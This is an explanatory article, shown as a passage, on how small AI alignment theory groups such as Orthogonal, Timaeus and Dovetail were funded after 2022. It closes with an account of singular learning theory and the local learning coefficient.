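# Small alignment theory organizations founded by independent researchers after 2022

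## Independent alignment research and its grants around 2022

Timaeus, Orthogonal and Dovetail Research are small organizations that work on AI alignment theory. Most of their founders first studied the subject alone, living on personal grants that lasted a few months. Orthogonal and Timaeus started in 2023 and Dovetail in 2024, when the ILIAD conferences began bringing such researchers together. By late 2026 Timaeus had merged into Resolution, a nonprofit with a $160 million grant.

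### The alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and of being able to tell that it does. Engineers train a modern system, a neural network, by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. This process selects for whatever internal machinery produces those scores. Different goals could earn the same scores in training but lead to very different actions elsewhere. The concern grows as systems become more capable, because their work becomes much harder for people to check. Many people in the field think that a misaligned system much smarter than humans could cause human extinction, which is why a small group of donors has funded research on the problem.

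Experimental alignment research tests models that already exist. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes one example, in which Joshua Clymer used a $1,500 grant to rent processors and test whether models that learn to follow instructions on one kind of task also follow them on very different ones. They mostly did not, and models that learned on easy tasks failed to follow instructions on hard ones even when they probably knew the right answer.

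Theoretical research works with definitions and proofs, and often concerns machines that nobody has built. Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* gives a typical example, the question of when one intelligence can trust another. An AI that can rewrite itself or design a smarter successor cannot predict the successor's actions in detail, so it has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. Demski looks for conditions under which safety properties would survive each such step. No experiment can directly test systems far beyond today's. A theorem of this kind could cover them, but only if its assumptions hold for the real machine, which is usually the hard part to establish.

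Demski's question belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents, goals and world models are. Very few people work on it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a catalogue of research agendas, estimated that more than 1,000 full-time people worked on adjusting the outputs of trained models, while most of the mathematical agendas had ten or fewer each. Its compilers spent about an hour on each entry, so the estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, but the gap is so wide that it would probably remain even if they were far off.

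### Living on a grant

An independent alignment researcher is someone who does alignment research on a personal grant, without an employer or a university post. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for years a main source of such grants and published lists of what it funded. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it paid out 327 grants totaling about $12.2 million, an average of roughly $37,000 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). Not all of that money went to AI, but a large share of the grants were stipends for one person to study or do research for some months.

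Several names on it recur in the history of the theory organizations. Tamsin Leake, who founded Orthogonal, received $30,000 for six months of work on formal alignment and agent foundations. Alex Altair, later of Dovetail, received $8,000 to develop a framework of optimisation, and his future colleague Alfred Harwood received $11,000 for six months. Liam Carroll received $8,000 for six weeks of writing about singular learning theory, the mathematics on which Timaeus later built its programme. John Wentworth, an established independent theorist, received a much larger grant of $180,000 for a year.

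Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, used industry pay minus 30% as a rough guide for stipends. He also thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Harwood's grant came to $22,000 a year, so probably many applicants asked for less.

Independent alignment researchers met colleagues mostly online and posted results on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, or on its more specialized sister site, the Alignment Forum. Readers reviewed the posts through comments and votes, doing much of what referees do for a journal. Posting on these sites was so standard that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had to make a special effort to include work that had not appeared there.

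Researchers applied again when their grants ran out. LTFF supported Logan Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months, and Zhang and colleagues count his work among the fund's successes. Smith's team found a way to pick out readable concepts inside language models at about the time that the AI company Anthropic published similar work. A senior researcher who saw a draft of that assessment objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, because only it gave others enough evidence to build on. Outsiders could still inspect the Smith team's result and argue about it.

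Theory was harder to judge. When Habryka assessed Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, he had engaged little with the central work and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on references and on the quality of Kosoy's contributions to other discussions, and the fund paid $100,000, half of a two-year stipend. He disagreed with Alexander Turner, another long-term grantee, about the research direction, but recommended $220,000 because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected. Both decisions look defensible, but Habryka based them much more on his view of the researcher than on a test of the theory.

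The funders did not consider independent research the ideal way to work. Thomas Larsen, recommending $50,000 for the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom, wrote that a job at an organization is generally more productive than independent research, and that he had encouraged Bloom to apply for one. Such jobs were scarce, so the grant was the fallback. In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund conceded that being a grantee could be quite a poor experience, and that trainees probably benefit a lot from mentorship and from working within an organization.

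Three programmes trained many of the newcomers:

- MATS (then SERI MATS) paired promising people with established alignment researchers for eight weeks, to prepare them for research of their own.
- AI Safety Camp put newcomers into small online teams, so that they could try out a first safety research project.
- PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, prepared researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences to apply what they knew to alignment.

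LTFF helped pay for all of these programmes. Caleb Parikh, who wrote up the MATS grant, noted that MATS offered fewer natural routes into a managed position than an internship would. The fund later reported that more than two-thirds of the scholars in a typical MATS cohort applied to it for funding afterwards. The number of trained people was growing faster than the number of jobs for them.

### Who paid

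LTFF took applications all year from anyone with a plausible project for the long-term future. Its managers, who were mostly part-time, could vote on contested grants, and they tended to fund a grant when one of them was very keen and the others were neutral. The fund estimated that $1 million paid for about ten person-years of work.

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was a far larger funder. It spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), its AI safety grants tended to run from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars into the low millions. Grants of that size left out most people who needed $30,000, but Open Philanthropy still supported them indirectly by supplying about 45% of LTFF's funding in 2022.

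The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money for a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF calls its method the S-process, with "S" for simulation. The donors agree on six "recommenders", who read the applications and discuss them using an app that simulates how the money would be divided. Applicants who cannot wait for a round to finish can ask for a faster "speculation grant". *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) put the size of one round, funded by Tallinn and the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, at $8–12 million. It described the usual recipients as charities and university-affiliated researchers, which did not include people working alone at home.

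Manifund entered the field in 2023 with regranting, in which a donor gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who award the money at their own discretion. Manifund began with about $2 million and 14 regrantors, each with $50,000 to $400,000, and expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. It published every grant along with the regrantor's reasons. By mid-2026 the total had reached $5.1 million in 331 grants, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. These sums are small by Open Philanthropy's standards, but Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) counts the first funding of Timaeus among them.

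An individual could ask LTFF or a regrantor for a stipend, but larger funding sources were easier to access for a group that was a legal entity and had a budget.

### The collapse of FTX

Manifund took the regranting idea from the FTX Future Fund, the field's new source of money for most of 2022. The fund, backed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and made grants worth around $100 million, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Its whole team resigned on 10 November. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their open letter, in which they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees never received money they had been counting on. Others tried to return theirs before they could be ordered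 to, according to a Reuters report cited by ABI (2023).

FTX's collapse also affected people beyond its own grantees. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it expected projects that had lost FTX funding to turn to it, and its own capital had shrunk along with the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. It announced that it would raise its bar for funding. It also paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" areas, which included AI risk, until 30 January 2023. In the meantime, it invited applications from people affected by the collapse. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022) allowed for quite indirect losses, such as those of a researcher who had expected a share of somebody else's FTX grant.

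For independent researchers the clearest record of what followed is LTFF's. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. By July 2023 it held just under $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that still cleared the bar. The next report shows how this looked to an applicant:

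| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Amount paid | $12.2 million | $5.4 million |
| Grants paid per month | about 20 | about 13 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

An applicant's chances had roughly halved. A rise in applications does not seem to be the main reason, since the fund decided 825 in the second period, or 75 a month, close to the 69 a month it had received in 2022. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later increases in the bar, which peaked around September 2023, to the fund's own shortage of cash, so FTX is not the whole explanation either. LTFF was also loosening its ties with Open Philanthropy at the time. By the spring of 2024 the bar had fallen back to about its early 2023 level, but anyone relying on successive six-month stipends had needed at least one renewal while it was higher.

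### MIRI gives up agent foundations

Theorists had one well-known alternative to grants, which was employment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000. MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it shifted towards a more engineering-heavy programme, and in December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". The agent foundations team continued its work, but MIRI did not try to expand it.

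In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it would now probably prioritize policy and communication over research. It thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent extinction, and that the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to listen. It now aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

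Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a note to the announcement, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. A commenter went further and questioned whether past failures showed that theory was hopeless. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence about what others might find. On that view, the field needed more people with independent starting points. This is close to the case for small theory groups, but it doesn't address MIRI's other worry, that theory might not be finished in time.

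In June 2024 MIRI (2024) reported that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the researchers on as an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, but decided against it. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status of its own.

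About a month later Abram Demski, an experienced theorist from MIRI, the field's best-known employer, was out of a job and had found no funding. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on MIRI's decision, and then on grant applications and job hunting. He opened an account on Patreon, where readers pledge monthly sums, and wrote that he would much prefer money from people who valued his work to regularly justifying it to grantmakers. One reader suggested that he also apply through Manifund so that American donors could deduct their gifts from tax.

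MIRI's retreat cannot explain the first of the new organizations, because Orthogonal and Timaeus were already running when it happened. LessWrong's *Organization Updates* dates Orthogonal's announcement to April 2023 and Timaeus's to October 2023, in the middle of the funding squeeze. The retreat did remove the obvious place to apply for theorists who came later.

| Organization | Start | Founders or origin | Agenda |
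|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | April 2023 | Tamsin Leake | Formal-goal alignment: write a goal as mathematics that would be safe to pursue, then build an AI that pursues it |
| Timaeus | October 2023 | Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Stan van Wingerden, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Developmental interpretability: use singular learning theory to study how structure forms in a neural network during training |
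| Dovetail Research | 2024 | Alex Altair | Agent foundations: define ideas such as "agent" and "structure" mathematically and prove theorems about them |
| ILIAD | 2024 | Conference series, which the umbrella organization Iliad now runs | Meetings for researchers in alignment theory |
| Resolution | June 2026 | Launched under the name Sequent; later absorbed Timaeus | AI alignment research |

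## How personal grants became organizational budgets

A typical stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported one person for some months. A group that wants to hire needs money it can promise to other people, preferably for a year or more. Orthogonal, Timaeus and Dovetail all secured this kind of funding in stages. Their founders named a research agenda, won a first grant that paid for several people, and then looked for larger sums, usually with an existing charity receiving the money for them. Funders wanted different evidence at each stage, and early on they asked for surprisingly little finished research.

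### Six months to test an agenda

Timaeus' start is the easiest to follow because its founders asked for money in public. In July 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden posted a proposal on Manifund for six months of research on developmental interpretability. They suspected that structure forms inside a neural network through phase transitions, or marked changes during training, and that finding these transitions would help people understand what the network had learned. Nobody knew how common the transitions were. The founders offered to look for them in a range of models and publish the results as papers. They expected to know by the end of the six months whether the agenda was viable.

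A funder could agree to this without believing that developmental interpretability would make AI safe. The founders could also point to a summit on singular learning theory that they had just run for about 40 people in person and 140 online, and the agenda had come out of it. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had published dozens of articles in related fields. The founders wanted part of the money for a fellowship to assess whether their work might speed up AI capabilities. They had no other funding yet but had sent similar applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and to Lightspeed Grants, another grant round whose largest funder was Jaan Tallinn.

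Four of Manifund's regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, backed the project. Their total was $112,000 early on and $142,000 when Timaeus announced its launch in October. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* gives $143,200 for the same four, and Timaeus later gave its initial budget as $145,000. Later additions and rounding probably explain the differences.

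The regrantors also knew things that were not in the proposal. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Richardson, who works for Manifund, considers this the ideal case for regranting, because donors who trust Hubinger can benefit from what he privately knows about other people. A stranger with the same proposal would probably have had a harder time getting funded. Hubinger later became one of Timaeus' two advisers.

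Hoogland told Richardson that the first grant let the team start months earlier, and was fairly sure that its being public helped win over SFF. Richardson thinks the later money would probably have come anyway. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) criticizes "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back, hoping another will pay. If this is common, a public first grant is worth more than its dollar amount.

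Manifund's attempt to quantify this is much less convincing. It credits Timaeus with a fifth of the $160 million that Resolution later received, treats that share as a return on investment, and concludes that the first regrant had grown 53-fold. The one-fifth share is a guess, and a large grant shows that a funder expects good research, not that any has been produced.

### What a fiscal sponsor does

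Larger funding came within months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus from its own process and $29,400 from Lightspeed Grants, $455,400 in all. It lists Ashgro, Timaeus' fiscal sponsor, as the "receiving charity". This arrangement let the founders accept a grant meant for charities before they had their own.

Many other grantees in the same round also received their money through another organization. The training programme PIBBSS received its grant through Epistea, MATS' London branch through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and the organizers of the singular learning theory summit received $20,000 through the Center for Applied Rationality. SFF described most of these grants, including Timaeus', as general support, which gave the founders more freedom than an LTFF stipend for a stated piece of work.

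Sponsors charge for their services. Timaeus's mid-2024 budget set aside $85,000 of $670,000 for its sponsor's costs and a financial buffer. Timaeus did not say how this was divided, so the sponsor's share was at most about 13% of the budget. New groups evidently still found sponsorship worthwhile, since Longterm Wiki's copy of SFF's grant list shows Ashgro receiving $79,000 in 2025 for the Agent Foundations Field Network.

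Orthogonal had the same sponsor. Leake, then on a $30,000 LTFF stipend, had announced the organization in April 2023, before it had the money to grow. Several researchers intended to work on its agenda full-time. Leake also hoped to run a fellowship for newcomers to try out the work, "provided we get adequate funding".

Orthogonal then did better than Timaeus in SFF's 2023 round. Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for it, split into a first tranche of $438,000 and a second of $55,000. Orthogonal had also received one of SFF's quick speculation grants, worth $275,000, which replaced the second tranche under the round's rules. It was therefore due the first tranche plus the speculation grant, or $713,000, almost 24 times Leake's stipend.

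SFF gave no reasons for individual grants, so it is hard to say what persuaded the funders. The sum is only weak evidence that experts in general found formal-goal alignment promising. SFF designed its process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and it warns readers not to take the results as the group's average opinion. SFF's own process recommended nothing for Orthogonal, but this isn't a clear rejection, because its recommenders already knew what Lightspeed had decided and were trying not to overfund anyone.

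Researchers could also get large grants without an organization. The same table has dozens of Lightspeed entries that look like the projects of single researchers, and one of them, "Payor Alignment Research", came to $266,000, considerably more than Timaeus had started with.

### From one runway to the next

Timaeus's funding was still insecure after SFF's grant. In February 2024 it had six people and enough money to last until October. It was paying well below the usual rates in AI safety and expected to lose excellent researchers if this continued. A few months later it had enough money to last until 1 January 2025. By then it had raised $800,000 from Manifund, SFF, LTFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

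It went back to Manifund in mid-2024 with Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a request for $670,000 to be spent over eight months:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Researchers and research assistants (3.4 full-time posts) | $355,000 |
| Core team and support staff (1.8 full-time posts) | $145,000 |
| Fiscal sponsorship and buffer | $85,000 |
| Computing | $55,000 |
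| Travel and research retreats | $30,000 |

This works out to about $193,000 per full-time person per year, of which about $144,000 is for staff. LTFF estimated about $100,000 for its own grants, so a year of one person's work cost much more at an organization, though that cost included computing and management that an independent researcher would have gone without.

A year earlier, the founders had proposed to find out whether their agenda was viable. Now they told donors it was, and offered to apply it to practical questions, such as how deeply safety training changes a model and whether their measurements could reveal hidden "backdoor" behaviour. They planned to submit the work to the main machine learning conferences.

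Donors gave $80,680, about an eighth of what Timaeus had asked for. One of them, Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR AI, publicly explained his reasons. He admired how well the team worked together and how much it had produced, but he had not examined the research in depth and did not understand singular learning theory well enough to judge it. He was also somewhat sceptical, because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain rather little. If this one failed too, he expected the team to notice and move on to something better. Gleave disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR AI's shared office. His reasoning closely resembles that of the LTFF managers who backed theorists because they trusted them. Forming an organization had given Gleave more evidence, mostly about how the team worked, but had not made the theory easier to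 assess.

Timaeus survived the shortfall. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it totaling $1,557,000, according to *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The grants were for operating expenses, so the founders could spend the money on whatever the organization needed. Good Ventures names the recipient as "Timaeus Research" and mentions no sponsor, which suggests that Timaeus had its own legal entity by then.

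By this time Timaeus had published a series of papers with the University of Melbourne and others, and had begun two applied projects with UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. It had also got its main measurement to work on models with billions of parameters. Getting it to work at that scale had been one of its biggest worries. In February 2025 Timaeus reported a staff of eight, soon to grow to as many as twelve, and a budget of around $2.5 million for the year, about 17 times its budget sixteen months earlier.

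Sources disagree about Timaeus' later income. Manifund's 2026 post lists two 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of $2 million and one of $1.5 million. The smaller one is probably the $1,557,000 that Good Ventures describes as two grants. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists another $276,000 for 2025, far too little to account for the $2 million grant. Good Ventures' figure is the safest to use. Hoogland also mentions grants from UK AISI but doesn't give amounts.

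### Dovetail's two kinds of money

Alex Altair built Dovetail with less formal structure. In early 2025, he described its finances in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. LTFF paid a $60,000 grant into his personal bank account, and he declared it as income on his US taxes. The offer allowed him to keep all of it as salary, but he spent much of it on paying other researchers, one of whom he had been paying out of his own pocket before the grant arrived.

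Dovetail at this stage had a name, a website and four paid fellows, but no budget separate from Altair's own. He wasn't sure whether it made sense to say that he had drawn a salary. He asked people who earned their living in AI safety not to donate, because passing the money through him would lose more of it to taxes and fees.

LTFF funded Altair even though, by his own account, he had yet to produce a research result after three years. He wrote that he was unsure how good he was at mathematics or at leading a group, though he had run a project at AI Safety Camp as an experiment. He took the grant as a strong sign that he was on the right track, but added that he had seen people win funding repeatedly and, in his opinion, use it poorly.

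Altair chose the name Dovetail because he wanted an agenda, rather than particular people, to define the group. He had more problems in mind than he could work on alone. But he did not yet consider Dovetail "an actual org", by which he mainly meant one with the money to hire people full-time for at least a year.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) brought him much closer to that in 2025. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail, under the name of Altair's colleague Alfred Harwood, among 15 "opportunity seeds" of up to £500,000 each. ARIA does not give the individual sums. Seeds are meant for smaller, more speculative projects and are separate from Safeguarded AI, the agency's £59 million programme in the same area.

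ARIA was an unusually good match for theorists. It believes that testing will not be reliable enough to certify very capable AI systems, because such systems could exploit situations beyond human experience, and that mathematical proof is a promising but neglected alternative. Dovetail, whose work is purely mathematical, did not need to add experiments to fit. Timaeus and the theorist Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL are on the same list. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out the case for the whole area, and Dalrymple was Timaeus' other adviser when it launched. ARIA therefore already knew Timaeus, though this does not show that Dalrymple favoured it.

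According to ARIA, the type of funding agreement depends on what it is funding and what kind of body receives the money. In an advertisement for new members, Dovetail (2025) said it planned to use ARIA's money to take on roughly four to six people at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year, for ten weeks at first, with extensions to a full year for some. It was especially looking for people in the UK, probably because the money came from the British government. Six people working full-time for a year would cost £216,000, less than half of ARIA's maximum, before the leaders' pay and other costs.

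The main published sums show how the purpose of the money changed as the amounts grew:

| Group | Funder and date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | LTFF, 2022–23 | $30,000 | Six months of Leake's research |
| Orthogonal | Lightspeed Grants and SFF, 2023 | $713,000 | General support |
| Timaeus | Manifund regrantors, 2023 | about $145,000 | Six-month test of an agenda |
| Timaeus | SFF and Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $455,400 | General support |
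| Timaeus | Manifund donors, from 2024 | $80,680 | Applied projects |
| Timaeus | Open Philanthropy, January 2025 | $1,557,000 | Operating expenses |
| Timaeus | ARIA | up to £500,000 | Singular learning theory for safe AI agents |
| Dovetail | LTFF, around 2024 | $60,000 | Fellows' pay or Altair's salary |
| Dovetail | ARIA, 2025 | up to £500,000 | More team members |

### Growing inside a host

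Kosoy once depended on LTFF stipends, but her group, CORAL, developed inside ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit that works mostly on AI policy. In mid-2025, ALTER (2025) announced that CORAL was now a separate organization with its own new funding, and that ALTER would keep helping with administration. A year later, ALTER reported that CORAL had funding from UK AISI, ARIA and Open Philanthropy until about the end of 2027. Kosoy's salary still came through ALTER.

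That is a longer horizon than Timaeus had reported at any point in its first two years. Hosting can also bring in money for the host. ALTER receives contract income and overheads, including from work for ARIA, which it can spend as it likes, whereas its grants from Open Philanthropy and SFF were for AI policy only. But a theory group first has to find an organization willing to host it, which is probably easier for a researcher as well known as Kosoy.

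Simplex, which studies the internal structure of neural networks, seems to have begun more like Orthogonal, with a grant to one researcher before the organization existed. SFF's 2023 table lists a $75,500 Lightspeed grant for "Shai Interpretability Research", probably referring to Adam Shai, who later co-founded Simplex.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had funded Leake's and Altair's early work, closed in 2026. Its managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that they had decided to step back, and that they shut the fund instead of handing it to successors because they believed donors had trusted them personally to use the money well. The fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million.

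EA Funds, which ran LTFF, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin leads full-time. Individuals can still apply at any time, as can new organizations and existing ones with a new project. Grants will typically be below $150,000, and the fund expects those above $300,000 to be rare. It accepts that most grants will achieve little and hopes a few great successes will make up for them. A newcomer therefore doesn't need a legal entity or a finished result to be eligible.

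These limits would have covered Leake's stipend, Altair's $60,000, and the $145,000 that started Timaeus, but would not normally cover a grant like the $455,400 that Timaeus received next. Successful applicants will still have to persuade a larger funder fairly soon, as the new fund intends. EA Funds expects a great deal of new money to reach AI safety and thinks the field has too few organizations able to spend it. It thinks a first grant of around $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. People who want to keep doing research alone may apply, but this reasoning applies less to them than to people who plan to found a group.

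The more immediate concern is that the fund started with only about $1 million, roughly what LTFF was spending each month in mid-2023. That would pay for sixteen grants the size of Altair's, or six of $150,000. The fund hopes to raise several times more. EA Funds also warned that replies would be slow in the first months and declined to promise response times until it could meet them, which is a problem for anyone whose stipend is about to run out. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, also wrote in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it could not rely on its evaluation of LTFF to judge a fund with a new team and scope.

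First-time applicants have other places to apply. Some of LTFF's managers planned to keep making grants part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons. Manifund was raising between $2 million and $5 million for its 2026 regrantors, who would each start with $50,000 to $200,000. The British government has also become a major funder. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and had £27 million for alignment research by the time it announced the first 60 grants.

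## Timaeus and singular learning theory

Timaeus spent its first grant looking for phase transitions in neural networks. Its main tool was singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models with redundant parameters. Within three years, Timaeus was using SLT to work out which data to train a network on.

### Why neural networks are singular

A neural network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts its data. One can picture the loss as a landscape over all possible settings of the weights, with training as a walk downhill.

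Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which every setting of the parameters gives a different prediction and the loss rises around the best setting like the sides of a bowl. A straight line through some points is a regular model, because changing its slope or height always gives a different line. If the slope is written as the product of two parameters, a and b, then doubling a and halving b doesn't change the line, so the best settings form a curve instead of a single point. If the right slope is zero, the best settings are those with a = 0 or b = 0, which form two crossing lines. The point where they cross is a singularity, and a model with this kind of redundancy is singular.

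Neural networks multiply parameters together at every layer, which makes them highly redundant. For example, if a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without changing what the network computes. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how complex a trained network is. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure of complexity that accounts for this redundancy.

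### The learning coefficient

A single parameter, w, is enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose one model has the loss w² and another has the loss w⁴. Both losses are lowest at w = 0, but w has to be set more precisely in the first model. To keep the loss below 0.0001, w has to lie between −0.01 and 0.01 in the w² model, an interval of length 0.02. In the w⁴ model, it can lie between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval of length 0.2.

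If the threshold becomes 10,000 times stricter, the w² interval shrinks by a factor of 100 and the w⁴ interval by a factor of only 10. In general, a threshold ε leaves intervals of length 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4). The exponent is the learning coefficient, λ, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. A lower λ means that more settings stay almost as good as the best one as the threshold tightens. The learning coefficient is also the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an already small error.

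With many parameters, volume replaces length. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so it depends only on the number of parameters. In a singular model, λ can be far smaller than d/2 and can differ between low points of the loss landscape. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is λ measured around one setting of the parameters, such as the weights of a trained network.

Watanabe's theory connects λ to Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all settings and shifts it towards those that predict the data well. The resulting distribution is the posterior. How much of it a region of settings receives depends on the region's free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the total weight there, and a region with a lower free energy gets a larger share. For n data points, Watanabe's expansion gives

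free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss at the best point in the region. The full formula also subtracts (m − 1) log log n, where m is a second property of the singularity called its multiplicity, and leaves a remainder that does not grow with n.

At n = 1,000, the λ log n penalty is about 3.5 for the w² model and 1.7 for the w⁴ model. If these were two regions of the same model with equal loss, the w⁴ region would get about 5.6 times as much probability, ignoring the smaller terms. But nL grows much faster than log n. Suppose the loss in the w² region is lower by 0.003. At n = 100, this lowers nL by only 0.3, and the w⁴ region still has more probability. At n = 1,000, it lowers nL by 3, which is more than the difference in penalties, so most of the probability moves to the w² region. SLT calls this kind of switch a phase transition. As data accumulates, the learner moves from a simple,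 less accurate solution to a more complex and accurate one.

### Measuring it in a real network

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of nearby settings − loss of the trained setting), with β = 1/log n

The nearby settings come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from the trained weights, SGLD takes many small steps, much as ordinary training does. Each step follows the slope of the loss on a small batch of data, but also includes random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. If these steps raise the loss a lot, the weights have little room to change and the LLC is high. For the one-parameter models, without the pull, the average loss is exactly 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

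The researcher has to choose how strong the pull is. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which tracked the LLC in small networks that learn to sort, describes the aim as covering one whole basin in the landscape without reaching its neighbours.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians had recently worked out the true coefficients, and found it accurate up to 100 million parameters. When they trained an image classifier, ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss was zero in most cases. The LLC therefore reflected differences between the networks that the training loss did not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents the LLC as useful for the same reason. But ResNet18's true LLC is unknown,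 so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar networks.

The estimator can also return negative values at very singular points unless someone retunes it, though the real quantity cannot be negative. SGLD also needs many passes through the data to converge. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a rival measure of local volume that needs few samples and doesn't depend on an artificial pull.

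### Phase transitions in a toy network

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest test of SLT's predictions, and it used a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane. In good solutions, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon, and some of these solutions leave out one or two features.

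The team derived the exact coefficients for two of these solutions. The five-sided arrangement has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687, and the six-sided one has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The six-sided λ is higher because three more parameters need definite values, and each adds 0.5. According to the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner should switch from five sides to six at about 600 data points. When the team sampled from the posterior, the switch happened between 600 and 700. The match is impressive because the formula strictly holds only as the number of data points goes to infinity.

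In practice, though, networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, rather than by Bayesian inference. Chen and colleagues ran SGD on the same problem and saw the loss stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly. The flat periods matched the polygon solutions, and the estimated LLC went up as the loss went down. SGD therefore visited many of the same solutions, but it never switched from five sides to six, a transition the Bayesian theory had predicted well. The team pointed out that the posterior can shift from one region to another even if a barrier stops SGD from crossing between them. They proposed a weaker hypothesis, that every transition in SGD training has an underlying Bayesian transition. The evidence for this was inconclusive in two of the cases they analysed.

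Timaeus acknowledged that two of its early papers were mostly or entirely finished before it launched. Judging by the dates, these were the ones on the estimator and the toy network. Its task after launching was to find out whether any of this work applied to language models.

### The dispute over phase transitions

When it launched in October 2023, Timaeus considered the strongest critique of its agenda to be that, although phase transitions do occur in training, nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment research. One commenter doubted that anyone had established a true phase transition outside toy networks. In physics, a phase transition requires a change in which solution minimizes an energy. Many real loss curves are S-shaped, with a sudden drop between two flat stretches, but this shape can appear without such a change when several parts of a network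 are useful only in combination.

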